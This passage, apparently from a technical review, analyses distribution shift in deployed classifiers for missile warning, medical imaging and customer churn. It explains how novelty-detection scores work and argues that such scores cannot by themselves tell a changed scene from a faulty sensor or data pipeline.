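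Even perfectly identifying the type of shift could leave its cause unknown. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method for telling changes in disease frequency from covariate shift, which matters because recalibrating the model's outputs can fix only the first. But if the method detects covariate shift, the hospital still doesn't know whether to look at its scanners or its patients, since a change in either can cause it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this confusion by describing the mechanism that changed separately from the effect on the data.

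Leest and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of assuming the wrong cause. They trained a classifier to predict which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service, then lowered the activity recorded in the data in two ways. In one test they included more users who really were less active. In the other they set activity to zero for a random half of the records, as a failed join might. Inactive users are more likely to leave, but users wrongly recorded as inactive are not, so the simulated failure changed $P(y\mid x)$ although nobody's behavior had changed.

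They then estimated the classifier's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, without using the new labels. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs and assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed. Its average error was 0.01 for the real change in behavior but 0.16 for the failed join. The other method, optimal transport, pairs new inputs with old examples and keeps the old labels, assuming that only the recording has changed. Its error was 0.41 for the change in behavior and 0.05 for the failed join. When both changes happened together, importance weighting had an error of 0.11 and optimal transport 0.36, while assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of only 0.06. The inputs alone aren't enough to choose between the methods, because different joint distributions of inputs and labels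 can have the same input distribution (Tasche, 2023).

### The repair test

A more practical way to assign a cause is to ask which link would have to be restored to make the classifier fit again. Let $e(a,b,c)$ be the error rate when the environment, sensor and pipeline are in conditions $a$, $b$ and $c$, with 0 for the condition at approval and 1 for the present one. The classifier is unfit now, so $e(1,1,1)$ exceeds the approved rate $e_0$. Restoring the sensor alone would reduce the error rate by

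$$e(1,1,1) - e(1,0,1),$$

which is close to what Leest and colleagues call the "repair gain". If $e(1,0,1) \le e_0$, restoring the sensor is enough, and it is reasonable to call the sensor the cause.

"Restore" must mean returning a link to its condition at approval, not compensating for a fault elsewhere. If a film absorbs 30% of the infrared, dividing every reading by 0.7 in the ground software might well make the classifier fit again. The sensor is still the cause, because the pipeline was working as approved before the correction. But compensating may be the only remedy available, since nobody will be sent to clean the optics of a satellite in geostationary orbit. The environment usually can't be restored either, so there the test is only a thought experiment.

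The test can give more than one answer. Say the approved miss rate is 2%, and the classifier originally missed 1% of launches. A film on the optics would raise this to 1.5%, and so would bright cloud. But a dimmed launch against bright cloud is very hard to see, so the classifier misses 6% when both are present. Removing either the film or the cloud would make it fit again. In other cases no single repair is enough. If a film or a failed join alone raises the miss rate to 4%, and the two together raise it to 7%, the operators have to fix both.

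One response is to divide the blame by averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. In the example of the film and the cloud, the film adds half a percentage point if it comes first and 4.5 points if it comes second, so the method would assign 2.5 points to each cause. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in scans of 53 patients from four centers, with outlines drawn by seven experts for comparison. When the expert changed, the paper attributed a 7.4% loss in accuracy to the outlines and 1.6% to the images. When the center changed, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines.

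The larger share went to whatever they had deliberately changed, which is encouraging, although the spread of each estimate was larger than the estimate itself. But operators can't tell from these shares what a repair would achieve. The film's share is 2.5 points, yet removing the film would lower the miss rate by 4.5 points. The effect of a repair also depends on current conditions. Leest and colleagues point out that the same failed join can be harmless in one population and damaging in another.

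### Hard cases

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a link has changed. $P(R\mid S)$ covers the sensor's response to every possible scene, including scenes it has never recorded. If the sensor would always have responded to a given scene in this way, it has not changed, however bad the resulting signal is.

Fog in the air and fog on the lens can produce the same blurred image. If wiping the lens makes the classifier fit again, the sensor was at fault, and if only a change in the weather helps, the cause was the scene. But suppose a ground camera's lens fogs whenever the air is humid, and the weather has just turned humid for the first time since approval. Either drier air or a wipe would make the classifier fit again. Strictly speaking, the scene changed, because this lens would always have fogged in such air. But an engineer who regards a dry lens as part of the sensor's approved condition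 could reasonably call the fogging a sensor fault.

Metrologists would group these cases differently. JCGM's *influence quantity* covers anything that does not affect the measured quantity but changes the relation between the reading and the result, such as the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod. If the aim is to measure the brightness of a rocket's exhaust, fog in the air and fog on the lens are both influence quantities. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), from an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that such influences can come from the measured system, the equipment or the environment. A detector that warms up in sunlight could therefore count as a changed sensor or a changed environment, unless the operators have decided beforehand whether sunlight on the instrument is part of the scene.

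The cause is easier to identify when sunlight saturates a healthy detector. Suppose a detector element can report at most 4,095, and that on an unlimited scale a launch would read 6,000 and sunlight glinting off a cloud would read 10,000. The element reports 4,095 for both, as it would have when new, so the scene is responsible and there is nothing in the sensor to restore. Retraining won't separate the two identical readings either, although the classifier might use neighboring elements or later frames. If the sunlight is strong enough to damage the detector, the answer to the repair test changes once the sun has moved on, because the scene is then back to normal and only repairing the sensor would help.

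An adversary who dazzles the satellite with a laser has the same effect as strong sunlight, so the changed link is again the scene. This hostile act counts as environmental novelty because the definitions classify a change by where it occurs, regardless of who is to blame. Jamming can change either the scene or the pipeline, depending on its target. False radio signals that enter a radar's antenna are part of what the radar senses, so they belong to the scene. Noise that drowns out a satellite's transmission to its ground station corrupts the pipeline, because it alters an intact signal after the sensor has produced it.

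A camera with automatic exposure is probably the most difficult case. In poor light it keeps the shutter open for longer, which blurs moving objects. Restoring the light would make the classifier fit again, but so might setting the exposure by hand. If "the sensor" includes the rule that sets the exposure, nothing about the sensor has changed, and the cause is the scene. If "the sensor" means the camera at its approved exposure, the sensor has changed. Storkey's discussion leans towards the latter view, since he gives a camera that moves from a well-lit to a badly lit area as an example of domain shift. The repair test can't decide between these definitions. (If a software update changed the exposure rule itself, there would be no such doubt, and undoing the update would be the repair.)

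Replacing a sensor with a better one also changes $P(R\mid S)$, and the repair test then awkwardly implies that the operators should bring back the old one. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on scans from a powerful 3-tesla scanner that a hospital then uses with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. The signal has changed although neither scanner is broken, and moving from 1.5 to 3 tesla could cause trouble too. An upgrade isn't degradation, but it changes the same link, and the sensible response is to retrain or retest the classifier on data from the new sensor. If new ground software arrives at the same time as the new sensor, as could happen with FORGE and the successors to SBIRS, bringing back just the old sensor or just the old software may not be enough.

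Finally, suppose someone feeds realistic exercise data into a live warning channel, as happened at the North American warning headquarters in 1979. The classifier reports a launch when there is none. The sensor is working and nothing unusual is in front of it, but the model's input no longer depends on the sensor's signal, so $P(X^*\mid R)$ has changed. Disconnecting the exercise data restores the pipeline and makes the classifier fit again. If the exercise instead used a projector to shine a simulated plume into the sensor, the problem would be in the environment. The sensor and pipeline would be working correctly, and the operators would have to remove the projector.

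## What an input-novelty score measures

An input-novelty detector computes its novelty score $s(x)$ from the model's input $x$ alone. It receives no separate information about changes in the scene, the sensor or the pipeline that produced $x$.

Researchers have proposed dozens of input-novelty scores, most of them based on the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training examples, or the error a second network makes in reproducing the input. These quantities can give conflicting results for the same input, and none of them is an error rate.

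### How detectors compute the main scores

The cheapest score uses the classifier's own output. A network's last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The novelty score is $1-\max_k p_k$. An input counts as familiar if one class gets nearly all the probability, and as novel if the classes share it evenly.

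Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* that a classifier's probabilities have to add up to one over the classes in its training set. There is no class for "none of these", so something entirely new can still get a confident label. They trained a small network on only the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7. It gave low confidence to photographs of house numbers, but higher confidence to photographs of everyday objects, random noise and the unseen digits 1, 5 and 9.

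Distance scores compare the input with the training data more directly. They usually work on features, which are the numbers in one of the network's inner layers. A nearest-neighbor score is the distance from the input's features to those of the most similar training example, or the most similar few. A Mahalanobis score first fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class, with center $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma$. It then measures how far the input's features $h$ lie from the nearest center, in units that allow for the spread:

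$$D(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)}.$$

A reconstruction score uses a second network, normally an autoencoder, which compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Developers train this network only on familiar data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. The score is the squared difference $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

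(The earlier point that an input-only detector misses altered weights applies to the autoencoder, and to distances between raw inputs. Confidence and feature distance depend on the classifier's weights, so damage to those weights can change them.)

A toy classifier shows how the scores differ. It uses each track's brightness $x_1$ and change of speed $x_2$, both scaled so that zero is the middle of the training data. Launches in the training set center on $(2,0)$ and false tracks on $(-2,0)$, each with a standard deviation of 1 in brightness and 0.5 in change of speed. The raw scores are $x_1$ for "launch" and $-x_1$ for "not a launch", so $x_2$ has no effect on the label. The autoencoder's bottleneck holds only one number, so it keeps $x_1$, which varies most, and always returns 0 for $x_2$. Its error is therefore $x_2^2$.

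| Track | $(x_1,x_2)$ | Label and its probability | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | $(2,\,0.5)$ | Launch, 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Faint launch | $(0.2,\,0)$ | Launch, 0.60 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Bright launch with an odd change of speed | $(3,\,3)$ | Launch, 0.998 | 6.1 | 9 |
| New rocket that resembles a false alarm | $(-2,\,0)$ | Not a launch, 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
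| *Flag if* | | *below 0.70* | *above 2.4* | *above 0.96* |

The odd launch, for instance, is one standard deviation brighter than the average launch and six standard deviations from it in change of speed, so its distance is $\sqrt{1^2+6^2}\approx 6.1$. A nearest-neighbor score would also be high. If the most similar training track were at $(2.5,\,1)$, the distance would be $\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}\approx 2.1$.

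The confidence score flags only the faint launch, and the other two scores flag only the odd one. The classifier labels both launches correctly. It mislabels only the new rocket, which none of the scores flags.

### What each score responds to

A classifier's confidence falls when an input moves towards the boundary between two classes. It doesn't fall merely because an input is novel, however strange the input is, and it can even rise. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instrument in images from gallbladder surgery. When the network labeled familiar images "grasper", the average probability was 79%. When it gave the same label to images from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which showed instruments it had no classes for, the average was 94%.

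A distance score responds to different changes in the input depending on which layers' features it uses. Later layers mostly keep the information the classifier needs to assign labels. In the surgery images, moderate smoke often drifted across areas without instruments and barely changed the network's later features. Early layers keep edges, shapes and colors, so a distance score that includes them is much more sensitive to a change of scanner.

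Reconstruction error rises when an input contains patterns that the autoencoder's bottleneck can't encode, so it can miss changes that make an input simpler. For example, if an autoencoder is linear, dimming an image to 70% of its brightness shrinks each error to 70%, and the squared error to 49%. A film on the optics that dimmed images this way would lower every image's novelty score while hiding faint launches. Practical autoencoders are not linear and may behave differently, but it is unsafe to assume that a degraded image always reconstructs badly.

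### Setting the threshold

Each threshold in the table would flag about 5% of tracks like those in training, if the figures follow bell curves. Accepting 95% of familiar data is a common research convention. Developers should set the threshold on data kept out of training, because networks tend to fit their training examples unusually well.

In missile warning, with 6,500 events a month, the conventional 5% rate means about 325 flags a month when nothing has changed. To get down to ten, the operators would have to set the threshold so that only 0.15% of familiar tracks exceed it. Only about 15 tracks in a sample of 10,000 would be above that threshold, so its position would be rather uncertain. The detector would also miss more novel inputs.

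Developers who have examples of what the detector should catch can choose the threshold that best separates those examples from familiar data. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tuned detectors on some kinds of novel image and tested them on others, because the novel images a detector encounters in use will differ from those the developers collected. Tuning and testing on the same kinds would have made the detectors look better than they are.

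### One input or a batch

Scoring inputs one at a time can pick out one strange track among thousands, but it can easily miss a small change that affects them all. Suppose a calibration error adds 0.25, or half a standard deviation, to every track's change of speed in the toy example. Hardly any individual track would look odd. The reconstruction score would flag about 16 of 200 tracks instead of the usual 10, which could be chance. But the average change of speed over those 200 tracks has a standard error of only 0.035, so a test on the average would find a shift of seven standard errors.

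Batch tests have the opposite weakness. One unprecedented rocket in a month's 6,500 events makes no visible difference to an average. They can also go off for harmless reasons: if a country launches more rockets of a familiar type, the average brightness rises although every track is ordinary. The calculation also assumes independent tracks, whereas real ones may share the same weather. (Monitors that update a running total with each input, instead of waiting for a batch, come up in a later section.)

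Unfitness is an excessive error rate, so it too is a property of a set of inputs, not a single input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) consider a similar definition, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. They note that this definition could reveal a decline in accuracy over time, but that most detectors instead address whether to trust the model's label for a single input.

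### Novel inputs and wrong labels

For that problem, Guérin and colleagues argue that novelty is the wrong target. They call the inputs that a model labels correctly its scope. A perfect monitor would reject everything outside the scope and nothing inside it. A novelty detector can reject novel inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar-looking ones that it gets wrong. The boundary of novelty is also vague. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened test images, one network's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%, and it isn't obvious whether such images should count as novel.

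To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every novel image and no familiar one, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. They used three sets of small photographs as familiar data and paired each with nine novel sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three with adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a network. With two network designs, that made 54 scenarios. The median share was below 93% even for new classes. It was lower still for altered and adversarial images, and the classifier labeled many of those flagged images correctly.

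The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends partly on how many of the test images are novel. A perfect detector catches every error on a novel image, so all the errors it misses are on familiar ones. If a classifier mislabels 7% of 1,000 familiar images and all of 1,000 images from new classes, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,070 errors, or 93%. With only 100 novel images it would catch 100 of 170, or 59%, although neither the detector nor the classifier has changed. Operators who approved the classifier at a 7% error rate have also already accepted the 70 errors that the detector misses. So the experiment is good evidence that novelty detection doesn't make a classifier safe, but weaker evidence that it misses a rise in the error rate.

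Their comparison of six real monitors doesn't have this problem. They scored each monitor in all 54 scenarios, once for finding novel images and once for finding errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding novel images. Someone who chose a monitor by its novelty results could easily pick one that catches fewer errors.

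Outside-the-Box also worked better when it was fitted only to training images that the network classified correctly. One network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios.

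*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) also defines which inputs a monitor should accept by whether the classifier gets them right. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true class $y$, the monitor should accept $x$ if $f(x)=y$ and reject it if $f(x)\neq y$. Earlier researchers had disagreed about images that show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, with some wanting detectors to accept all of them and others to reject all of them. Under this model-specific definition, the answer depends on the classifier, so a sketch of a dog may be acceptable for a robust network but not for a weak one.

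Averly and Chao tested this with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. No detector was best at everything, but the network's maximum class probability often beat newer methods at finding mistakes on familiar classes, whether the style was familiar or not. The more accurate a network was on unfamiliar styles, the easier it was to detect its remaining mistakes.

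A drawback of this definition is that "out-of-distribution" comes to mean "misclassified" and no longer describes how the input relates to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes novelty from error, and uses "misclassification detection" for finding errors on familiar data. Separate terms seem clearer for locating a fault, because a model can misclassify an input that is not novel.

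In the image benchmarks, an object from a new class always gets a wrong label because the right one isn't on the list. In missile warning, the label "not a launch" covers everything except launches, so a classifier that gives it to an unfamiliar type of industrial fire is correct, though perhaps only because nearly everything is not a launch. Novel inputs may therefore cause fewer errors in missile warning than in the benchmarks, but the errors that matter are those on unfamiliar rockets.

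A control system can cope with novelty too. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They estimated how likely the resulting movements would have been under the training conditions. The likelihood fell sharply for many settings in which the network still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The network did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths, but low likelihood was a poor guide to which changes were harmful.

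### The case for novelty detection

The main argument for novelty detection is that it needs no true labels while the classifier is in use. It can flag the first unfamiliar input, before any known error, whereas counting missed launches reveals unfitness slowly.

Input novelty also matters because a classifier's approval rests on tests, which are evidence about the kind of data tested. If a track is unlike anything in the test set, operators can't infer much about it from the approved error rate, even if the classifier happens to be right. Cao and colleagues, writing about medical diagnosis, say that a safe system should withhold its answer on cases outside its validated expertise. On this view, a flag means that evidence of fitness is missing, which is a weaker claim than unfitness but still useful to know.

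Guérin and colleagues could accept most of this. They stress that the same monitors serve both purposes and run in the same way, so monitors judged by errors need no labels in service either. The disagreement is over how to test a monitor beforehand. Developers need novel inputs with true labels to count the errors it catches. These are easy to get for ordinary photographs, but there are no tracks from a rocket that doesn't exist yet. Developers of missile-warning software could and should count errors on simulated or archived launches, but for truly new conditions they may have to settle for testing whether the monitor detects the difference.

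### Photographs under controlled light and camera settings

Most of these benchmarks alter images digitally, after a camera has taken them. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed the physical conditions instead. They displayed 2,000 photographs, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's sensitivity to light (ISO), shutter speed and aperture.

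They split the originals in half. They photographed each image in one half with 64 combinations of manual settings and each image in the other half with 27, using each combination once with the lamps on and once with them off. This produced 128,000 and 54,000 photographs. They also took five pictures of every image on automatic exposure under each lighting condition, which added 20,000. The full collection of 202,000 photographs is called ImageNet-ES, for environment and sensor.

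EfficientNet-B0, the classifier in the detection tests, correctly classified 88% of the originals but only 51% of the photographs taken on automatic exposure. It averaged 58% over the 27 manual settings and reached 84% with the best one. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, and it may not handle a bright screen in a dark room well. Some photographs from the best settings were so pale that people would struggle to recognize the object, while some from the worst settings looked fine.

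Baek and colleagues tested five detectors: maximum probability; ODIN, which refines it; ReAct and ASH, which adjust the network's internal values before scoring; and ViM, which combines features with class scores. When they first plotted the scores from three of these detectors, original photographs and images of textures from outside the classes formed two distinct groups. The ImageNet-ES photographs spread across the whole range from familiar to novel, although every one showed a known class. Labelling them all novel or all familiar would therefore be wrong for a large share of them.

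Under the model-specific definition, maximum probability separated correct from incorrect labels fairly well, but ViM did not. Across the 54 combinations of light and manual camera settings, confidence generally fell with accuracy for maximum probability and ODIN, but the relationship was weaker for the three newer methods. ViM's scores even moved towards "familiar" as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the classifier got wrong. Yet ViM did best of the five methods on five standard collections of new classes. Baek and colleagues suspect that years of work on detecting new classes have made detectors worse at handling changes in light and camera.

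That suspicion is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one main classifier and five detectors. The photographs show a flat, glowing screen, which doesn't reflect light as solid objects do. The camera was also working correctly throughout, and while a badly chosen shutter speed can imitate some effects of a failing sensor, it can't imitate a dead detector element or a drifting offset.

A harder successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, followed in 2025. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both collections for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP was correct on 88% of the original images, but with automatic exposure its accuracy dropped to 49% on ImageNet-ES and 38% on the successor. A method called Lens, which takes 27 photographs of each scene at different settings and keeps the one the model labels most confidently, raised these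 figures to 82% and 61%. The model's confidence is evidently quite informative about which photograph it will label correctly.

Confidence isn't fully reliable, because some badly exposed photographs also get confident labels. Im and colleagues instead selected several photographs whose features had averages and spreads close to those of ImageNet, then took a vote among the model's labels for them. Label accuracy reached 88% and 67%, two to three percentage points better than the best combination of Lens with another method. The gain could come from the distance score, the voting or both. The study didn't measure error detection, so the result doesn't overturn the finding that maximum probability is the better monitor. But it suggests that distance from the training data can help with sensor problems if developers choose the features well.

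### Badly acquired images and unseen classes

Some medical benchmarks report a detector's scores separately for each kind of novelty, because an average can hide large differences between them. Cao and colleagues distinguished images unrelated to the task, such as a photograph of a cat; incorrectly acquired or prepared images, such as a chest X-ray taken from the side instead of the front; and correctly acquired and prepared images of a disease absent from the training data. They tested a range of detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides.

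Many detectors coped adequately with unrelated and badly acquired X-rays, although the "incorrect" group for chest X-rays also included images of children, which are not acquisition faults. None detected unseen diseases in chest X-rays significantly better than chance across repeated trials. The held-out conditions included collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts, which a radiologist would not generally consider subtle, but the rest of such an X-ray looks like any other, so the detectors had little difference to detect.

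*DIAGNOSE* (2022) uses similar categories to choose training images. According to the paper, badly acquired images should be harder to filter out than unrelated ones because their content overlaps with that of good images.

Gutbrod and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, with 24 detectors and 14 datasets. They argue that developers should test whether a detector notices a change of scanner, even when the classes stay the same, because medical training data is often too limited for a model to cope with one. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Some of their results, in percent, are:

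| Detector | Tumor slides: new scanner | Tumor slides: other tumor types | Surgery: smoke | Surgery: other instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 99 | 92 | 65 | 97 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 59 | 63 | 56 | 76 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58 | 62 | 34 | 55 |
| Maximum probability | 53 | 56 | 32 | 50 |

The 32% for smoke means that smoky images usually got more confident labels than clear ones. Maximum probability was the better monitor for ImageNet-ES but was close to useless here, so results from one kind of image may not hold for another.

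Gutbrod and colleagues caution that the strong result in the top row may mislead, because most of the slides with other tumor types also came from a different scanner or laboratory. When both the tumor and the scanner were new, the many-layer detector separated the images almost perfectly. When only the cell type was new, with the same scanner and institution as in training, its performance dropped markedly. Much of its apparent ability to detect new tumors therefore came from detecting new scanners. The detector also benefited from examples of novel images, which its developers' method uses to weight the layers and which operators may not have.

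In missile warning, a new rocket seen by the old satellite corresponds to a new tumor seen on the old scanner. If the medical results carry over, a novelty detector would be much worse at detecting the new rocket than at detecting a change of satellite. No public test of this is known.

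## Why a novelty score does not identify its cause

Suppose developers built a detector that responded equally well to a new rocket, a failing sensor and a software fault. Its flags still wouldn't show which of them had occurred, for reasons that have nothing to do with how it computes the score:

1. A novelty score depends only on the inputs that reach the model.
2. Changes in the scene, the sensor and the pipeline can all produce the same distribution of inputs.
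3. When they do, they also produce the same distribution of scores, so the scores contain no information about which change occurred.

To make this precise, let $g$ be any rule that names a cause after examining the inputs $X^*$. If causes $A$ and $B$ give $X^*$ the same distribution, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_A\big(g(X^*)=A\big)=\Pr\nolimits_B\big(g(X^*)=A\big).$$

So a rule that correctly detects a failing sensor 90% of the time will also report a sensor failure 90% of the time when the scene has changed instead. This holds for any rule $g$, so a bigger network or a better score doesn't help. Using a batch of inputs doesn't help either if both causes give the whole batch the same distribution.

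Operators may still have good reason to suspect one cause. If sensor faults have been three times as common as novel scenes, the odds after a flag are three to one in favor of a sensor fault. But those odds come from maintenance records, and the score hasn't changed them.

Two causes often produce similar but not identical inputs. Let $d$ be the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability under one cause and its probability under the other (the total variation distance). If both causes are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule for identifying the cause from an input is right with probability $(1+d)/2$, which is 55% when $d=0.1$. Reducing the input to a single score can lower $d$ but never raise it.

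The argument therefore depends on step 2, and on how often different causes really do produce the same inputs.

### Three causes of the same readings

Suppose a satellite's readings of ordinary background used to average 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and now average 6 with the same standard deviation. A detector flags any reading more than 1.96 from 10, which was 5% of readings before the drop. The drop has at least three possible explanations. The scene may be 4 units dimmer because cold, high cloud has moved in. The sensor may have developed an offset of −4. Or the ground software, which subtracts a stored dark level from each reading, may be subtracting 4 too much.

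To see the effect on a classifier, suppose it labels each patch of background "cloud" or "clear". A patch counts as cloud if its true brightness is below 8, and the classifier applies the same rule to its input. Ignoring sensor noise, the results are:

| What changed | Average scene | Average sensor signal | Average model input | Inputs flagged | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5% | 0% |
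| Scene 4 units dimmer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 98% | 0% |
| Sensor offset of −4 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 98% | 95% |
| Pipeline subtracts 4 too much | 10 | 10 | 6 | 98% | 95% |

The three changes produce identical inputs and identical scores, but very different error rates. If the scene is dimmer, the classifier correctly reports cloud. If the sensor or pipeline is at fault, it mistakes clear ground for cloud whenever the true brightness is between 8 and 12.

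The causes also need different repairs. Adding 4 to every reading would fix the sensor or pipeline fault, but if the scene really is dimmer, the same correction would make a good classifier wrong 95% of the time.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing exactly how inputs and labels were jointly distributed in training, and how inputs are distributed now, isn't enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's current error rate. Doing so also requires assumptions that determine how labels relate to the current inputs.

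Garg and colleagues illustrate this with overlapping bell curves, but two kinds of track are enough. Say 1,000 training tracks included 100 launches, of which 80 were bright, and 900 false tracks, of which 180 were bright. A classifier that labels every bright track "launch" gets 200 of them wrong, or 20%. Later, the share of bright tracks rises from 26% to 50%. Here are two possible reasons:

- Launches have become much more common and now make up half of all tracks. The classifier still errs on 20% of launches and 20% of false tracks, so its error rate is still 20%.
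- A new filter in the ground software discards about 65% of faint tracks at random. Of the original 1,000 tracks, 260 bright and 260 faint ones would remain. The classifier would get about 187 of these 520 wrong, or 36%.

(Operators might notice that the filter had halved the number of tracks. A score for single tracks, or a comparison of proportions, ignores that clue.)

One objection is that inputs often predict errors well in practice. A method by Garg and colleagues sets a confidence threshold so that, on held-out data from the original conditions, the share of inputs on which the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold equals its error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimate of the new error rate. Across image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

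This result is useful, but it depends on the kinds of shift in those benchmarks. In the cloud example, the method would give the same estimate for all three changes, although the true error rate is 0% for one of them and 95% for the others. Garg and colleagues accept that their method, like any other, must fail for some shifts.

### Less active customers or a failed join

The same ambiguity arises in commercial machine learning. In the music-streaming experiment of Leest and colleagues (2026), recorded activity can fall because customers listen less or because a failed join fills in zeros.

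A made-up example shows why importance weighting and optimal transport give different answers. Of 100 earlier customers, 20 were inactive and 10 of those left the service, while 80 were active and 8 of those left. Now 60 of every 100 customers appear inactive.

Importance weighting, which assumes the change is real, gives each earlier inactive customer a weight of 3 and each active one a weight of 0.5, so it predicts that $3\times10+0.5\times8=34$ will leave. Optimal transport turns the old set of inputs into the new one with the least total change. Here it moves 40 active customers to "inactive" and keeps their old outcomes, so it predicts that 18 will leave, as before. Either of two causes could have produced these same inputs. If a join failed for a random half of the records, 18 would be correct. If customers had really become less active, and inactive customers still left at the old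 rate, 34 would be correct.

In the experiment itself, the average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was best when its assumption held, but worse than doing nothing when it didn't. Leest and colleagues don't show that their two simulations produced identical inputs. Adding more of the less active users probably leaves a somewhat different pattern from setting half the records to zero, and a good enough rule might detect the difference. So the experiment shows that assuming the wrong cause can do harm, but it doesn't prove that the right one was impossible to identify.

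In a larger test, Leest and colleagues gave their method a record of which pipeline faults had been simulated. The method reproduced those faults on old labeled data and reweighted the result to match the current population. For missing data in the streaming case, its average F1 error was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.16 for optimal transport and 0.11 for assuming no change. When four faults occurred at once, the errors fell as the method received information about more of them. The improvement came from evidence about the pipeline that the inputs did not contain.

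The same case also showed that a large shift can do little harm. In one week, a failed join affected a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. An error in how the software classified payment methods mattered more.

### Faults that leave a signature

The strongest objection to the argument is that step 2 is often false. Real faults leave signatures, such as pixels that stay dead in every frame, changes that begin suddenly, or impossible values. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes in its survey that engineers use specific methods to identify sensor faults.

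Some signatures are strong evidence about the cause. If a detector element can report at most 4,095 and the model receives a reading of 5,000, neither the scene nor a fault in that element can explain it, so something between the element and the model must have changed the number. A dark spot that stays in the same place in the image while the satellite's view sweeps across the ground is probably not a feature of the ground.

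*VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a novelty detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel. A featureless image patch may show something plain, like a wall, or its pixels may be dead. The detector therefore measures how consistently each location stays featureless over successive frames.

One test of a novelty detector used driving recordings with six simulated corruptions. A frame with "hot" pixels, which constantly report extra activity, always scored as more novel than a clean one, even at the mildest setting. At the most severe setting, over windows of about three seconds, data with blanked-out regions scored higher than clean data 99% of the time. This figure fell to 48%, no better than guessing, without the part of the detector that examines spatial patterns. Different corruptions evidently affect different parts of the score, so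 reporting those parts separately gives more diagnostic information than reporting a single number.

But each type of corruption can have several causes. Rana and colleagues list dead pixels, physical damage and a blocked view as possible reasons for a blanked-out region. A burst of extra activity could come from electromagnetic interference, flickering light or a saturated sensor. A change in the overall event rate could come from the sensor's settings or the texture of the scene. Rana and colleagues also compared corrupted recordings only with clean ones, and didn't test whether the detector could distinguish a damaged camera from an unfamiliar road.

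Locating the shift more precisely does not identify its cause either. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) developed the optimal-transport method that Leest and colleagues tested, in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. The method also estimates which parts of the input account for a loss of performance. For a vision system, it can highlight the region of the image where the change reduces performance. The paper's illustration gives specks on the lens and stray light as possible causes, and either could affect the same region.

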